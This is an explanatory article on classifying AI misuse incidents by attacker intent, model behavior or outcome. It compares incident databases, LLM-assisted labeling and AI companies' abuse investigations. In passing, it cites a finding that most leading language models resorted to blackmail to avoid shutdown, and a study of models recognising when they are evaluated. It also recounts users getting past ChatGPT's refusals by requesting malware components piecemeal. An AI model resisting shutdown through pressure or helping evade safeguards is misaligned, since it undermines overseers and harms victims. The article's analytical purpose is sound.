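# Classifying AI misuse incidents by attacker intent or by observed model behavior

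## What is being classified: purpose, model behavior and harm

AI incident classification means sorting events in which an AI system played a part in harm. Nonprofits and international bodies run public databases of these events, AI companies publish accounts of abuse on their own services, and a few legislatures now require developers to report the most serious cases. All of them label incidents, but the labels describe different things. "Fraud" and "accident" describe what somebody was or wasn't trying to do, "fabricated a legal citation" describes what a system did, and "financial loss" describes the damage. One event can carry all of these labels, but anyone who wants to count incidents has to choose a set of categories, and that choice determines which events are counted together. Purpose is the hardest to record, since a log of what a system did seldom includes the user's reason for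 asking.

### Incidents and near misses

The AI Incident Database uses the word "incident" partly because it covers both intended harm, such as fraud, and unintended harm, such as a collision. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the director of the nonprofit behind the database, describes the collection in 2018 as a spreadsheet without a name for its contents. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have left out intended harm, "vulnerabilities" and "threats" did not sound like events, and "misuse" and "crashes" were too specific.

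Two definitions are now the most widely used. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people ..." in which an AI system "is implicated". They count a system as implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The other definition is from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. They list four kinds: harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human or other protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Both definitions require harm, or at least near harm,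 and a system that contributed to it, but neither mentions intent.

Atherton and McGregor count some near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents. A near miss qualifies if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system interrupted it. One example is a voice-cloning scam in which the victim is about to transfer money and a bank employee steps in. Perset and Aranda would instead call this event an "AI hazard", a separate category for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

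If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, the AI Incident Database can list the event because the help came from outside. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked. This affects misuse statistics, since by the same reasoning a request for help with a fraud would normally stay out of the database if the model refused it, whatever the person intended.

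Sources disagree on whether a near miss counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses, but found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still listed the boundary between a realized incident and a near miss as unsettled, and found the same split in legislation.

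### Misuse

Misuse is a person's use of an AI system to cause harm or break the rules of use, so calling an event misuse involves a judgment about the person's purpose. Some writers define the term more broadly than others. Perset and Aranda write of "intentional or unintentional misuse", which is broad enough to include someone who innocently uses a tool for a job it was never built for. Atherton and McGregor limit the term to cases where a person or organization "intentionally uses AI to cause or facilitate harm".

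In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of AI Incident Database cases for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) accepts that misuse can be non-malicious, as when students have a chatbot do their homework and learn less, but analyzes only the malicious kind. A count of "misuse" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these senses it uses.

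### Three facts about one event

An incident record can describe a person's purpose (what they wanted to bring about), the model's observed behavior (what logs or outputs show it did), and the outcome (the harm or near harm that followed). These do not always match, so a record of one cannot stand in for the others.

A caller emails an invoice to a clerk in a company's accounts department. The caller then takes thirty seconds of the finance director's speech from a conference video, uploads it to a commercial voice-cloning tool and types a request to pay the invoice that day if possible. The clerk hears the request over the phone in the director's voice and pays €40,000.

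In one case, the caller is a fraudster and the invoice is forged. In another, the caller is a colleague playing a prank, who has attached an old invoice from a former supplier and plans to call back in five minutes to confess. The clerk pays the invoice before that call. The supplier has gone bankrupt, and the company never gets its money back.

The tool's logs, including the typed sentence, are identical in both versions, and the loss is the same. Only the caller's purpose differs. The voice company's servers hold no evidence of that purpose, so an investigator would have to look elsewhere, perhaps in the caller's messages or bank account. The table adds the variant in which a bank employee stops the fraudster's payment.

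| | Fraud | Prank | Fraud stopped by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Steal money | Amuse colleagues | Steal money |
| Observed behavior | Clones a voice, reads out a sentence | Clones a voice, reads out a sentence | Clones a voice, reads out a sentence |
| Outcome | €40,000 lost | €40,000 lost | Near miss |

An intent-based scheme sorts mainly by purpose, so it groups the completed fraud with the stopped one and puts the prank elsewhere. An outcome-based scheme groups the completed fraud with the prank. A behavior-based scheme groups all three, since the tool did the same thing each time.

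The prank is hard to classify with existing vocabularies. Atherton and McGregor treat "misuse" and "failure" as two overlapping ways of looking at an incident, and note that a deepfake scam can be misuse even though the tool worked as designed. However, the prankster did not intend harm, and the tool did not fail. If the tool's terms of use forbid cloning a voice without consent, the prank is still misuse in the broader, rule-breaking sense, so "misuse" and "intended harm" are not interchangeable.

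Official forms mix the categories too. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the ways a system can be connected with an incident, and sensibly separates malicious use of a working system from errors by its developer, operator or user. Yet it puts "overreliance and intentional misuse" under one heading, which covers both a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion and someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Sidhu and colleagues divide taxonomies into those that classify causes and those that classify harms. That division is sound, but a person's purpose and a system's behavior are both causes, so they are easy to confuse.

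### Whose intent?

An incident record may have a field for intent without specifying whose intent it means. In the payment fraud, it could mean the intent of the caller or of the company that built or runs the voice tool, and some writers would add the model.

Hoffmann distinguishes misuse, in which only the user intends harm, from "harm by design", in which the developer does too, as with apps made to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Regulators can use this distinction to decide whether to act against the developer or the user, but it is hard to apply. Outsiders generally cannot see which model underlies a harmful system, so they often cannot tell whether someone misused an ordinary model or had one built for the purpose.

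Other schemes are vaguer about whose intent counts. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalog of AI risks compiled at MIT, defines a risk as intentional when it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", but does not specify whose goal. It records separately whether a human or an AI caused the risk, so a risk can be labeled both "AI" and "intentional". About 5 percent of the catalog's risks have both labels and occur after deployment.

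Such wording affects how the voice-clone case is classified. Under the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* taxonomy, an incident is "deliberate or expected" if the system acted more or less as at least one party responsible for it expected. The voice tool did what its maker expected, so both the fraud and the prank would qualify. A later version, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, records whether anyone intentionally developed or deployed the AI to perform the harm. For the fraud, the answer is no if the voice company counts as the deployer and yes if the fraudster does. Atherton and McGregor list attackers among possible deployers.

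Whether a model can have intentions of its own is disputed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets aside consciousness and free will and argues that systems pursuing an objective show "functionally intentional behaviour", a notion that could help separate different sources of harm. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) connects such descriptions with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals to predict what it will do, without making any claim about its real nature.

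The objections concern responsibility and evidence. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires both a causal part in events and agency structured by reasons and commitments, and that language models lack such agency. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models can identify when someone is evaluating them, an ability they named "evaluation awareness". The paper argues that this mental vocabulary goes beyond the findings.

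*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) connects model behavior to human responsibility. Its example is a finding that more than 80 percent of leading language models resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown. It argues that if such conduct serves a goal that a person gave the system, that person's responsibility grows, much as the law traces responsibility when a child or a domesticated animal causes harm.

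A record-keeper can leave this dispute open by recording what the model did. Anyone with the logs can check the statement "The agent sent a threatening email after reading that it would be shut down", while "The agent wanted to survive" is an interpretation of that behavior. If the model's output states a goal, the record should include that too, as model output.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and carelessness

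People can be to blame for harm they did not want. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, recognizes four states of mind, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person acts purposely when causing the result is that person's "conscious object", according to the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *General requirements of culpability* (2022). LawShelf illustrates knowledge with a woman who bombs a plane to kill two passengers and kills a hundred people in all. She kills the two purposely and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she did not want them to die but knew they would. A reckless person sees a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

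The prankster's state of mind could fit any of the three lower levels. The prankster may have known that the clerk always pays at once and that the money would be gone, may have seen the danger and taken the chance, or may never have thought of it. New Jersey's statute also applies the question to each element of an offense separately. This matters here because the prankster deceived the clerk on purpose but did not cause the loss on purpose. From the label "intentional" alone, a reader can't tell whether it refers to the deception or to the loss.

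Schemes with only two categories must divide this scale at some point. In the text reproduced in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means purposely, so a prankster who merely knew what would happen did not act intentionally. Slattery and colleagues' definition depends on whether an outcome was expected, so it would seem to count the same prankster's act as intentional. Hoffmann regards intentionality as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Two databases could therefore report different shares of intentional incidents for the same events.

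### What the records are for

The best choice among these classifications depends on how people want to use the records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists several uses, including preventing repeats, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurers. Any scheme can reasonably be judged by how well it serves three broad uses: liability, trend detection and safety learning.

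Liability is the question of who must pay for a harm or be punished for it. Courts treat a planned act and a mistake differently, and the fraudster and the prankster could expect very different outcomes. Trend detection means finding out whether a kind of harm is becoming more common. This requires comparing the number of incidents with exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars. Companies are putting more of them on the road while each mile becomes safer, so the total number of crashes could rise even as the technology improves.

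The aim of safety learning is to find out what to change so that an incident does not happen again. The caller's purpose may hardly matter here, since a rule that clerks call back before paying could have stopped either a fraud or a prank. But the people best placed to supply the details have reasons to withhold them. Companies need a catalog of their systems' failures to build better products, as McGregor observed, but this safety data overlaps with product liability, which makes collecting it politically difficult.

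## How public incident databases assign their labels

In early 2024, fraudsters stole $25 million from the British design firm Arup. Prakash's *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (2024) reports that they posed as the company's chief financial officer on a video call using a deepfake, a synthetic video that imitates a real person. An employee in Hong Kong joined the call and transferred the money.

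The editors and software that added this fraud to public databases worked from news stories, without the fraudsters' messages or the deepfake tool's logs. Most incidents on record were added the same way, so an intent label in a public database is usually a judgment about what journalists wrote.

### From news story to database entry

Anyone can submit a story to the AI Incident Database. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an editor first stores it as a "report", meaning a source document, and then looks for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, the editor attaches the report to it. Otherwise, the editor can open a new incident if the story gives adequate evidence of an event that meets the database's definition. A second outlet's article or a later lawsuit about the same event does not create a new incident. For example, the database has 30 reports on the Arup fraud under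 one incident, number 634.

The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. None of these fields is for intent. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out speculative motives and, usually, their own interpretation of anyone's intent. Purpose still gets into the record through the deployer field, which in the Arup incident contains the word "Scammers". A search for that deployer returns incidents that share a purpose, although no editor labeled them by intent.

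Software does much of the labeling at the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. It groups news stories into records and generates a summary and a reason for each classification. Every story gets one of several labels, including "incident", "hazard" and "complementary information", which covers responses to a harm and other background. One record of the Arup loss, the OECD's *Deepfake Scam Causes $25 Million Loss, Prompts Security Innovation from Ethereum Co-founder* (2024), contains thirteen stories: five incidents, four hazards and four pieces of complementary information. The hazard stories are about a forecast that deepfakes would make identity checks unreliable. Two outlets ran a story under the same headline. The software labeled both copies complementary information, although it found no reported harm in one and a realized harm in the other.

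The OECD record has fields for the type of harm, its severity, the industry, the people affected and the system's task, but not for intent. The word "maliciously" appears in two of the thirteen explanations, where nobody could count it reliably. A second OECD record, *Deepfake video call leads to $25M fraud* (2024), covers the same theft in a story about deepfake scams in general. The software's explanation for that record's label mentions misinformation and damage to reputations instead of the lost money. A count of OECD records could therefore include this fraud twice, under different harms.

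The third large collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, which also accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public as "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and causes or could cause harm. The Arup fraud clearly meets this definition. The repository's labels are meant for a general audience. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), the harm taxonomy developed for the repository, aims to help citizens report violations and journalists and auditors investigate them. Like the OECD's monitor, it classifies incidents by outcome.

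These differences in definition and method affect the totals. Hoffmann and Frase (2023) noted in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository both showed steep growth in incidents, but their totals differed substantially. Dependence on the press also skews the mix of cases. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents events that attract attention, and suggests that it may contain too many cases of human misuse relative to less visible harms.

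### Four sets of labels

The editors of the AI Incident Database leave most of the analysis to outside researchers, who add their own sets of labels, or taxonomies, to the records. The database's *List of taxonomies* says these researchers are responsible for their labels. Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy covered every incident in the database.

CSET's first taxonomy, *CSETv0*, dates from 2021 and covers 100 incidents. Two annotators coded each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. The scheme has fields for harm (type and severity), system behavior (for example, whether the system failed because its surroundings changed) and purpose ("Probable level of intent").

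The second version, *CSETv1*, focuses on harm. CSET developed and applied it between June 2022 and June 2024. An incident counts as AI harm only if an identifiable person or thing suffered harm, or could have, and that harm is directly linked to an AI system's behavior. Annotators reach this judgment by answering narrower questions, such as whether the event was a test and whether the harm might have been avoided if the technology had behaved differently.

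Hoffmann and Frase distinguish tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological damage, because outsiders can observe and verify tangible harm, so different people record it more consistently. If a child sees a violent video, for example, a bystander can see the video and the child's tears but not the psychological harm. The same reasoning suggests that intent labels will be inconsistent, since nobody can directly observe an attacker's purpose.

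Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal backgrounds. By then, 214 incidents had *CSETv1* labels.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is closer to a behavior-based scheme. Pittaras and McGregor designed it in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (2023) to record what a system was for (the goal), how its makers built it (the method) and which technical faults led to the harm (the failure). News stories nearly always include the goal, often the method and rarely the fault. Annotators therefore take the goal from the story, look up earlier incidents with the same goal, and infer the method and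 then the fault from those cases and their own expertise.

In the paper's example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The software's goal, translation, is clear from the reports, but an expert inferred its faults, which include limited training data.

GMF's expert annotators read the available reports and mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they are only fairly confident. They also link the label to the passages that support it and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time, they marked only 48.68 percent of the labels known and the rest potential. These labels describe technical facts, which a company could in principle confirm from its own files, whereas a person's purpose may not be recorded in any file.

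GMF has no intent field and is poorly suited to classifying deliberate misuse. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is used to record technical failures, and that a deepfake can cause harm without one.

The fourth set consists of two taxonomies from Slattery and colleagues' risk catalog at MIT. The domain taxonomy sorts incidents by subject into seven domains and 23 subdomains. The causal taxonomy has fields for entity (whether a human or an AI was the main cause), intent and timing. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for 988 incidents.

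| Field | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |
| Three largest domains | Malicious actors and misuse 283; AI system safety, failures and limitations 261; discrimination and toxicity 219 |

Classifying an incident under the largest domain, "malicious actors and misuse", depends on the actor's purpose, so the taxonomy requires judging intent even though it otherwise sorts by subject. The domain is also broader than its name suggests. Its subdomain for fraud and scams includes plagiarism in education, whereas Hoffmann excluded students' use of AI for homework from malicious misuse.

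### The intent fields, word for word

*CSETv0*, *CSETv1* and the MIT causal taxonomy each have a field that looks like a record of intent. The table compares their wording.

| | CSETv0 | CSETv1 | MIT causal taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the field | "Probable level of intent" | "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" | "Intent" |
| Test for intent | The system acted "more or less as expected" by a party responsible for it | The system was "designed to do harm" | The source presents the risk as an "expected" outcome of pursuing a goal |
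| Label for doubtful cases | "Unclear" | None in the definition | "Other" |
| Published counts | 4 deliberate or expected, 72 accident, 24 unclear | None among the published charts | 416 intentional, 560 unintentional, 12 other |

*CSETv0* calls an incident an "accident" if the harm came from "the system acting in an unexpected way", whatever anyone else was trying to do. In one of Hoffmann's examples of malicious misuse, antisemitic groups online labeled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search then showed the ovens to people who typed that phrase. The groups plainly acted on purpose, but Google presumably did not expect its search engine to return those pictures, so an annotator could reasonably have called the event an accident.

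An annotator could also argue the opposite, because the search engine matched words to images as its designers intended. The answer depends on whether "as expected" refers to the mechanism or the result, and on who counts as responsible. In the AI Incident Database, being responsible means having "operational control" over the system. A troll who manipulates someone else's search engine lacks that control, unlike a fraudster who runs a deepfake program on a private computer.

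In *CSETv0*, annotators judged that the system had behaved unexpectedly in 72 cases and more or less as expected in 4, and found the evidence contradictory or too thin in 24. These counts therefore shouldn't be read as 72 innocent mistakes and 4 attacks. The sample is also old. CSET coded it in 2021, before chatbots and image generators came into wide use, and the most frequent developers in it are Google, Amazon, Tesla and Facebook.

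*CSETv1* comes closer to recording intended harm, but its question does not match the explanation below it. The question includes the word "deployed", which can cover an ordinary voice-cloning tool like the one in the invoice fraud. The explanation mentions only systems "designed" to do harm, which would exclude that tool. Annotators would code most deepfake frauds differently depending on which text they followed.

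*CSETv1* adds a useful distinction between a harmful purpose and an unplanned result of pursuing it, which the other two fields cannot record. If a system was built for harm, annotators also record whether the reported harm was the expected one or a different one. An autonomous weapon that strikes its target would therefore get a different answer from one that kills a bystander.

The MIT field is the broadest of the three because any goal qualifies. It would probably cover another of Hoffmann's examples, in which online marketplaces were accused of rigging their search results to favor their own products. The harm to competitors was an expected result of a commercial goal, but there was no attacker in the ordinary sense.

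The published counts confirm that "intentional" does not mean "attack" in this taxonomy. Of the 416 intentional incidents, at least 127 must have an AI as their main cause, because only 281 incidents in the database have a human as their main cause and 8 have "other". At least 133 of the 416 must fall outside the domain of malicious actors and misuse, which contains only 283 incidents.

The fields differ most in how they treat doubt. *CSETv0* annotators chose "unclear" unless they found it "established or highly likely" that the system had acted as expected or unexpectedly, and they chose it in 24 percent of cases. The MIT field describes how a source presents a risk, so a news story that confidently calls something a scam is enough for a label. Only 1.2 percent of incidents were labeled "other".

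The two samples contain different incidents, so wording alone may not explain the whole gap. But it is implausible that purpose was in doubt in only 12 of 988 incidents that editors knew mainly from the press. Paeth and colleagues observe that some facts about an incident are unavailable to outsiders and others are unavailable to everyone, for example because no log survives, yet the MIT labels show little sign of either problem.

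### How a language model assigns the MIT labels

A language model produced the MIT labels in the AI Incident Database. Mylius built the tool while a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and describes it in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). He wanted a method that could keep up with a growing number of reports and apply new taxonomies to old incidents without people having to reread every case. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators needed three to five minutes per incident even when suitable labels already existed.

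In the version Mylius describes, the tool sent two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. For the first, the model read the reports, summarized the incident, listed the harms and assigned the domain, subdomain and causal labels, including intent. For the second, it rated the severity of each harm. The tool saved a short justification for every decision so that a person could later find out why a label was wrong. It also gave each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.

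Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the news reports had led the model to misjudge severity. The second request therefore included only a structured list of harms. The model assigns the intent label while reading the full reports, even though commentary probably influences judgments of intent more than judgments of severity. For example, a journalist who writes "scheme" instead of "error" suggests that the harm was deliberate. The confidence rating does not solve this problem, because it applies to the incident as a whole. A report can be detailed and reliable about the damage but contain nothing about purpose, and a single rating cannot show that difference. GMF's markers can show it because each label has its own marker.

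Mylius gives an error rate only for severity. Spot checks suggested that the tool's rating differed by one or two points from that of a person who read the same reports in roughly 20 percent of incidents, and by much more in some cases. Disagreement was more common for harms that require interpretation than for harms that can be counted. He attributed some of the largest gaps to thin or inconsistent reports and advised readers to treat trends in the data as illustrative.

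The pipeline has changed since then. A company called Arcola AI now runs it for MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a public website. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13 kinds of harm, up from ten, each scored on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The 20 percent figure comes from the earlier version and may be too high or too low for the current one. MIT now reports that about half of all incidents are labeled "intentional", compared with 42 percent of the 988 incidents on the AI Incident Database's page.

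### Do the coders agree?

Researchers usually check labels of this kind by having two coders work independently and measuring how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who guess will sometimes choose the same label. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each label 57 percent of incidents unintentional, 42 percent intentional and 1 percent other, much as in the MIT data. They would agree on about half by chance (0.57² + 0.42² + 0.01² ≈ 0.50). If they actually agree on 80 percent of incidents, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

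MIT states that the pipeline agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, but it gives no kappa and refers to a forthcoming article. Neither MIT nor Mylius has published an agreement figure for the intent field. CSET had two people code every incident, but the database's taxonomy pages do not give their rate of agreement on intent.

Two other projects that used language models on AI incidents have published figures, though for different tasks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested whether a model and several people agreed on which incidents matched a given topic. For injuries from autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For chatbots, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. Each topic had at most six pairs of human coders, and the paper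 describes the exercise as a sanity check. One model–human pair agreed perfectly, so the researchers thought the rater might have seen the model's answers.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) examined labels for what people did in response to incidents. Overall, agreement measured by kappa was 0.76 between two annotators, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each annotator. A widely used scale classes values above 0.80 as "almost perfect" agreement. But for one category, protections against conflicts of interest, kappa was 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and one of them.

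These results make MIT's statement about its own pipeline believable, but they also limit what a reader can conclude from it, because average agreement can be good even when coders hardly agree on one category. Intent could be such a category or an easy one, and a reader would need a separate agreement figure for intent to know which.

A high kappa for intent would show that coders apply the definition consistently, but not that their labels are true, because the model and the human experts read the same news stories. If a journalist wrongly reports that an employee leaked data on purpose, every coder may choose "intentional" and agree on a false label. Checking whether the label is true would require better evidence, such as a court's findings or the person's own messages.

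### The Arup fraud under each scheme

The table gives labels for the Arup fraud under five schemes. The labels in the OECD row are published, and those in the other rows come from applying each scheme's definitions to the reported facts.

| Scheme | Harm or behavior | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CSETv0 | Financial harm, moderate severity | Deliberate or expected |
| CSETv1 | Tangible harm: financial loss | Yes under the question; no or unclear under the explanation |
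| GMF | Goal: generating deepfake video (known). Method: a generative neural network (potential). Technical failure: none | No field |
| MIT | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; after deployment; caused by a human | Intentional |
| OECD monitor | AI incident; economic or property harm; content generation | No field |

The MIT row is a safe prediction because the pipeline gave the same labels to two earlier voice-cloning frauds in the AI Incident Database. In *Incident 200*, a caller imitated an executive's voice in 2019 and demanded €220,000 from a British energy firm. *Incident 147* is a $35 million theft from 2020. It also has *CSETv1* labels, but the public page shows only six of the fields, including the year and whether the AI was part of a physical machine, and omits the answer on intent.

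The *CSETv1* row is uncertain because nobody has publicly identified the tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether its maker designed it to do harm.

GMF is least useful here, since the tool presumably worked, but annotators have still applied it to both voice-cloning frauds. GMF has no label for how Arup approved payments, which an analyst would have to examine to learn what went wrong there.

Coders can easily infer intent in fraud of this kind, even without access to the fraudsters, because the impersonation and the missing money leave little doubt about purpose. Nearly one in five of the 988 incidents with MIT labels is in the fraud subdomain, and a validation sample with many such cases would make intent coding look more reliable than it is for other incidents. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions, a news story may not include the person's reason for asking, but the coder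 still has to choose a label.

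## How AI companies judge intent when they report abuse

AI companies can read conversations that journalists never see. They also know which email address was used to open an account, what else the user asked for, and whether several accounts seem to belong to the same people. They should therefore be better at judging intent than an editor who works from news stories. But their investigators rely heavily on evidence beyond the text of a request, and outsiders cannot check much of it.

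### From flag to published case

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a case usually begins with automated tools. These tools, which include blocklists and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), look for signs of harmful activity in what users write and do, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Outsiders can also report a user, according to the company's content moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti*.

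Trained employees then read the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behavior. OpenAI uses people at this step because software can pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewers can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer study, or decide that the user broke the rules. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account and tries to close the person's other accounts. The user can appeal.

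A small number of cases end up in public threat reports. OpenAI began publishing these in February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks of accounts by its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

The label on an account means something different at each step. A flag means software found a pattern, while a ban means reviewers think the user broke a rule. Breaking a rule doesn't require malice, so the prankster who cloned the finance director's voice could lose an account too. Usually only a published case explains who the users probably were and what they were trying to do.

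The misuse cases that companies publish are not a representative sample. Anthropic says the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, its September 2026 report on operations that used its Claude models, "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. A user whose account remains open is not necessarily innocent, either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

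OpenAI's format separates some things that incident databases mix. Each cyber case in the October 2025 report has sections headed "Actor", "Behavior", "Completions" (what the model wrote) and "Impact". No section is devoted to purpose, and the investigators' conclusions about it are scattered through the other sections, usually qualified with "likely" or "appears to".

### The gray zone

A dual-use request is the same whether it comes from a defender, an ordinary user or an attacker. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of such requests, which can be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its examples are translating text, modifying code and creating a website.

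In one case in the report, Russian-speaking users were developing malware. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malicious code, so they asked for components, such as code that reads the login data stored in a browser or uploads files through a Telegram bot. A company that makes password managers might need the browser code to import a customer's old passwords. OpenAI accepted that the outputs were "not inherently malicious" and concluded that the users had probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. It could not confirm this because it cannot independently verify what people do off its platform.

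A behavior-based scheme would classify this case as code generation, the same label it would give legitimate programming. An outcome-based scheme would have nothing definite to record, since OpenAI saw no victim. The case counts as misuse only because of the users' purpose, which OpenAI had to infer.

Single accounts can look even more ordinary. In a group of Korean-language accounts, each account seemed to be used for one narrow task, such as converting a Chrome browser extension for Apple's Safari or setting up a private network on a Windows server. A reviewer who saw only one of them could easily have taken the user for a freelance developer. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in an actor's behavior instead of judging each exchange with the model on its own.

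The gray zone also includes harmless users whose text looks malicious. OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to run them. A customer checking a suspicious message and a scammer polishing it both submit the same text. Software that flagged users based only on that text could flag more potential victims than criminals.

### Why most flags can be wrong

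Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags if malicious users are rare. Imagine 1,000,000 accounts that make dual-use requests, 0.1 percent of which belong to malicious users. A detector catches 90 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
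| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

The detector classifies about 99 percent of all accounts correctly, but only 900 of its 10,890 flags, about 8 percent, are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent accounts.

The result depends on the share of accounts that are malicious as much as on the detector. If that share were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the same detector would produce 9,000 true flags and 9,900 false ones, so about 48 percent of its flags would be correct. A company's flags could therefore become more reliable without any improvement to its detector, because more attackers had arrived.

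Human review helps, but it may still leave many mistaken bans. Suppose reviewers look at all 10,890 flagged accounts and correctly judge 95 percent of the malicious ones and 95 percent of the innocent ones. They would ban 855 malicious accounts and about 500 innocent ones, so 37 percent of the bans would be mistakes. Real reviewers might do worse, because the innocent accounts that reach them are the ones that look most like attackers.

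AI companies need evidence that is much more common among malicious accounts than among innocent ones. After a flag, the odds that an account is malicious are 900 to 9,990, or about 1 to 11. If a further piece of evidence is independent of whatever caused the flag, it multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among malicious accounts than among innocent ones.

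If attackers are twice as likely as other flagged users to hide their location with a VPN, finding a VPN raises the odds that the user is an attacker to 2 to 11, a probability of about 15 percent. Suppose the text of the request is the same, but investigators instead find that the account's email address has sent fraudulent messages. If such a link is a thousand times more common among attackers, the odds become about 90 to 1, a probability of 99 percent.

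### What turns a request into a finding of malice

Links between accounts, on and off the platform, are often the best evidence of intent. The Russian-speaking users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. They also ran several ChatGPT accounts and kept refining the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. In another case, someone registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files.

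The choice of targets can also reveal purpose. The users in that phishing case were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. A request for a polite email to an academic is unremarkable, but few innocent explanations remain when the same users send many such emails to these targets under invented names and also ask for help with malware. OpenAI also used the targets to infer whom the work was for, and found them consistent with the needs of Chinese intelligence.

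Investigators also compare their findings with other organizations' reports. The activity of the Korean-language accounts overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI banned the accounts but said it could not independently attribute them to North Korea. This distinction is sensible because evidence can show that an operation is malicious well before it shows who is behind it. But if one company labels an account malicious because it resembles activity in another company's report, the two reports are not independent, and an error in the earlier report can spread to the later one.

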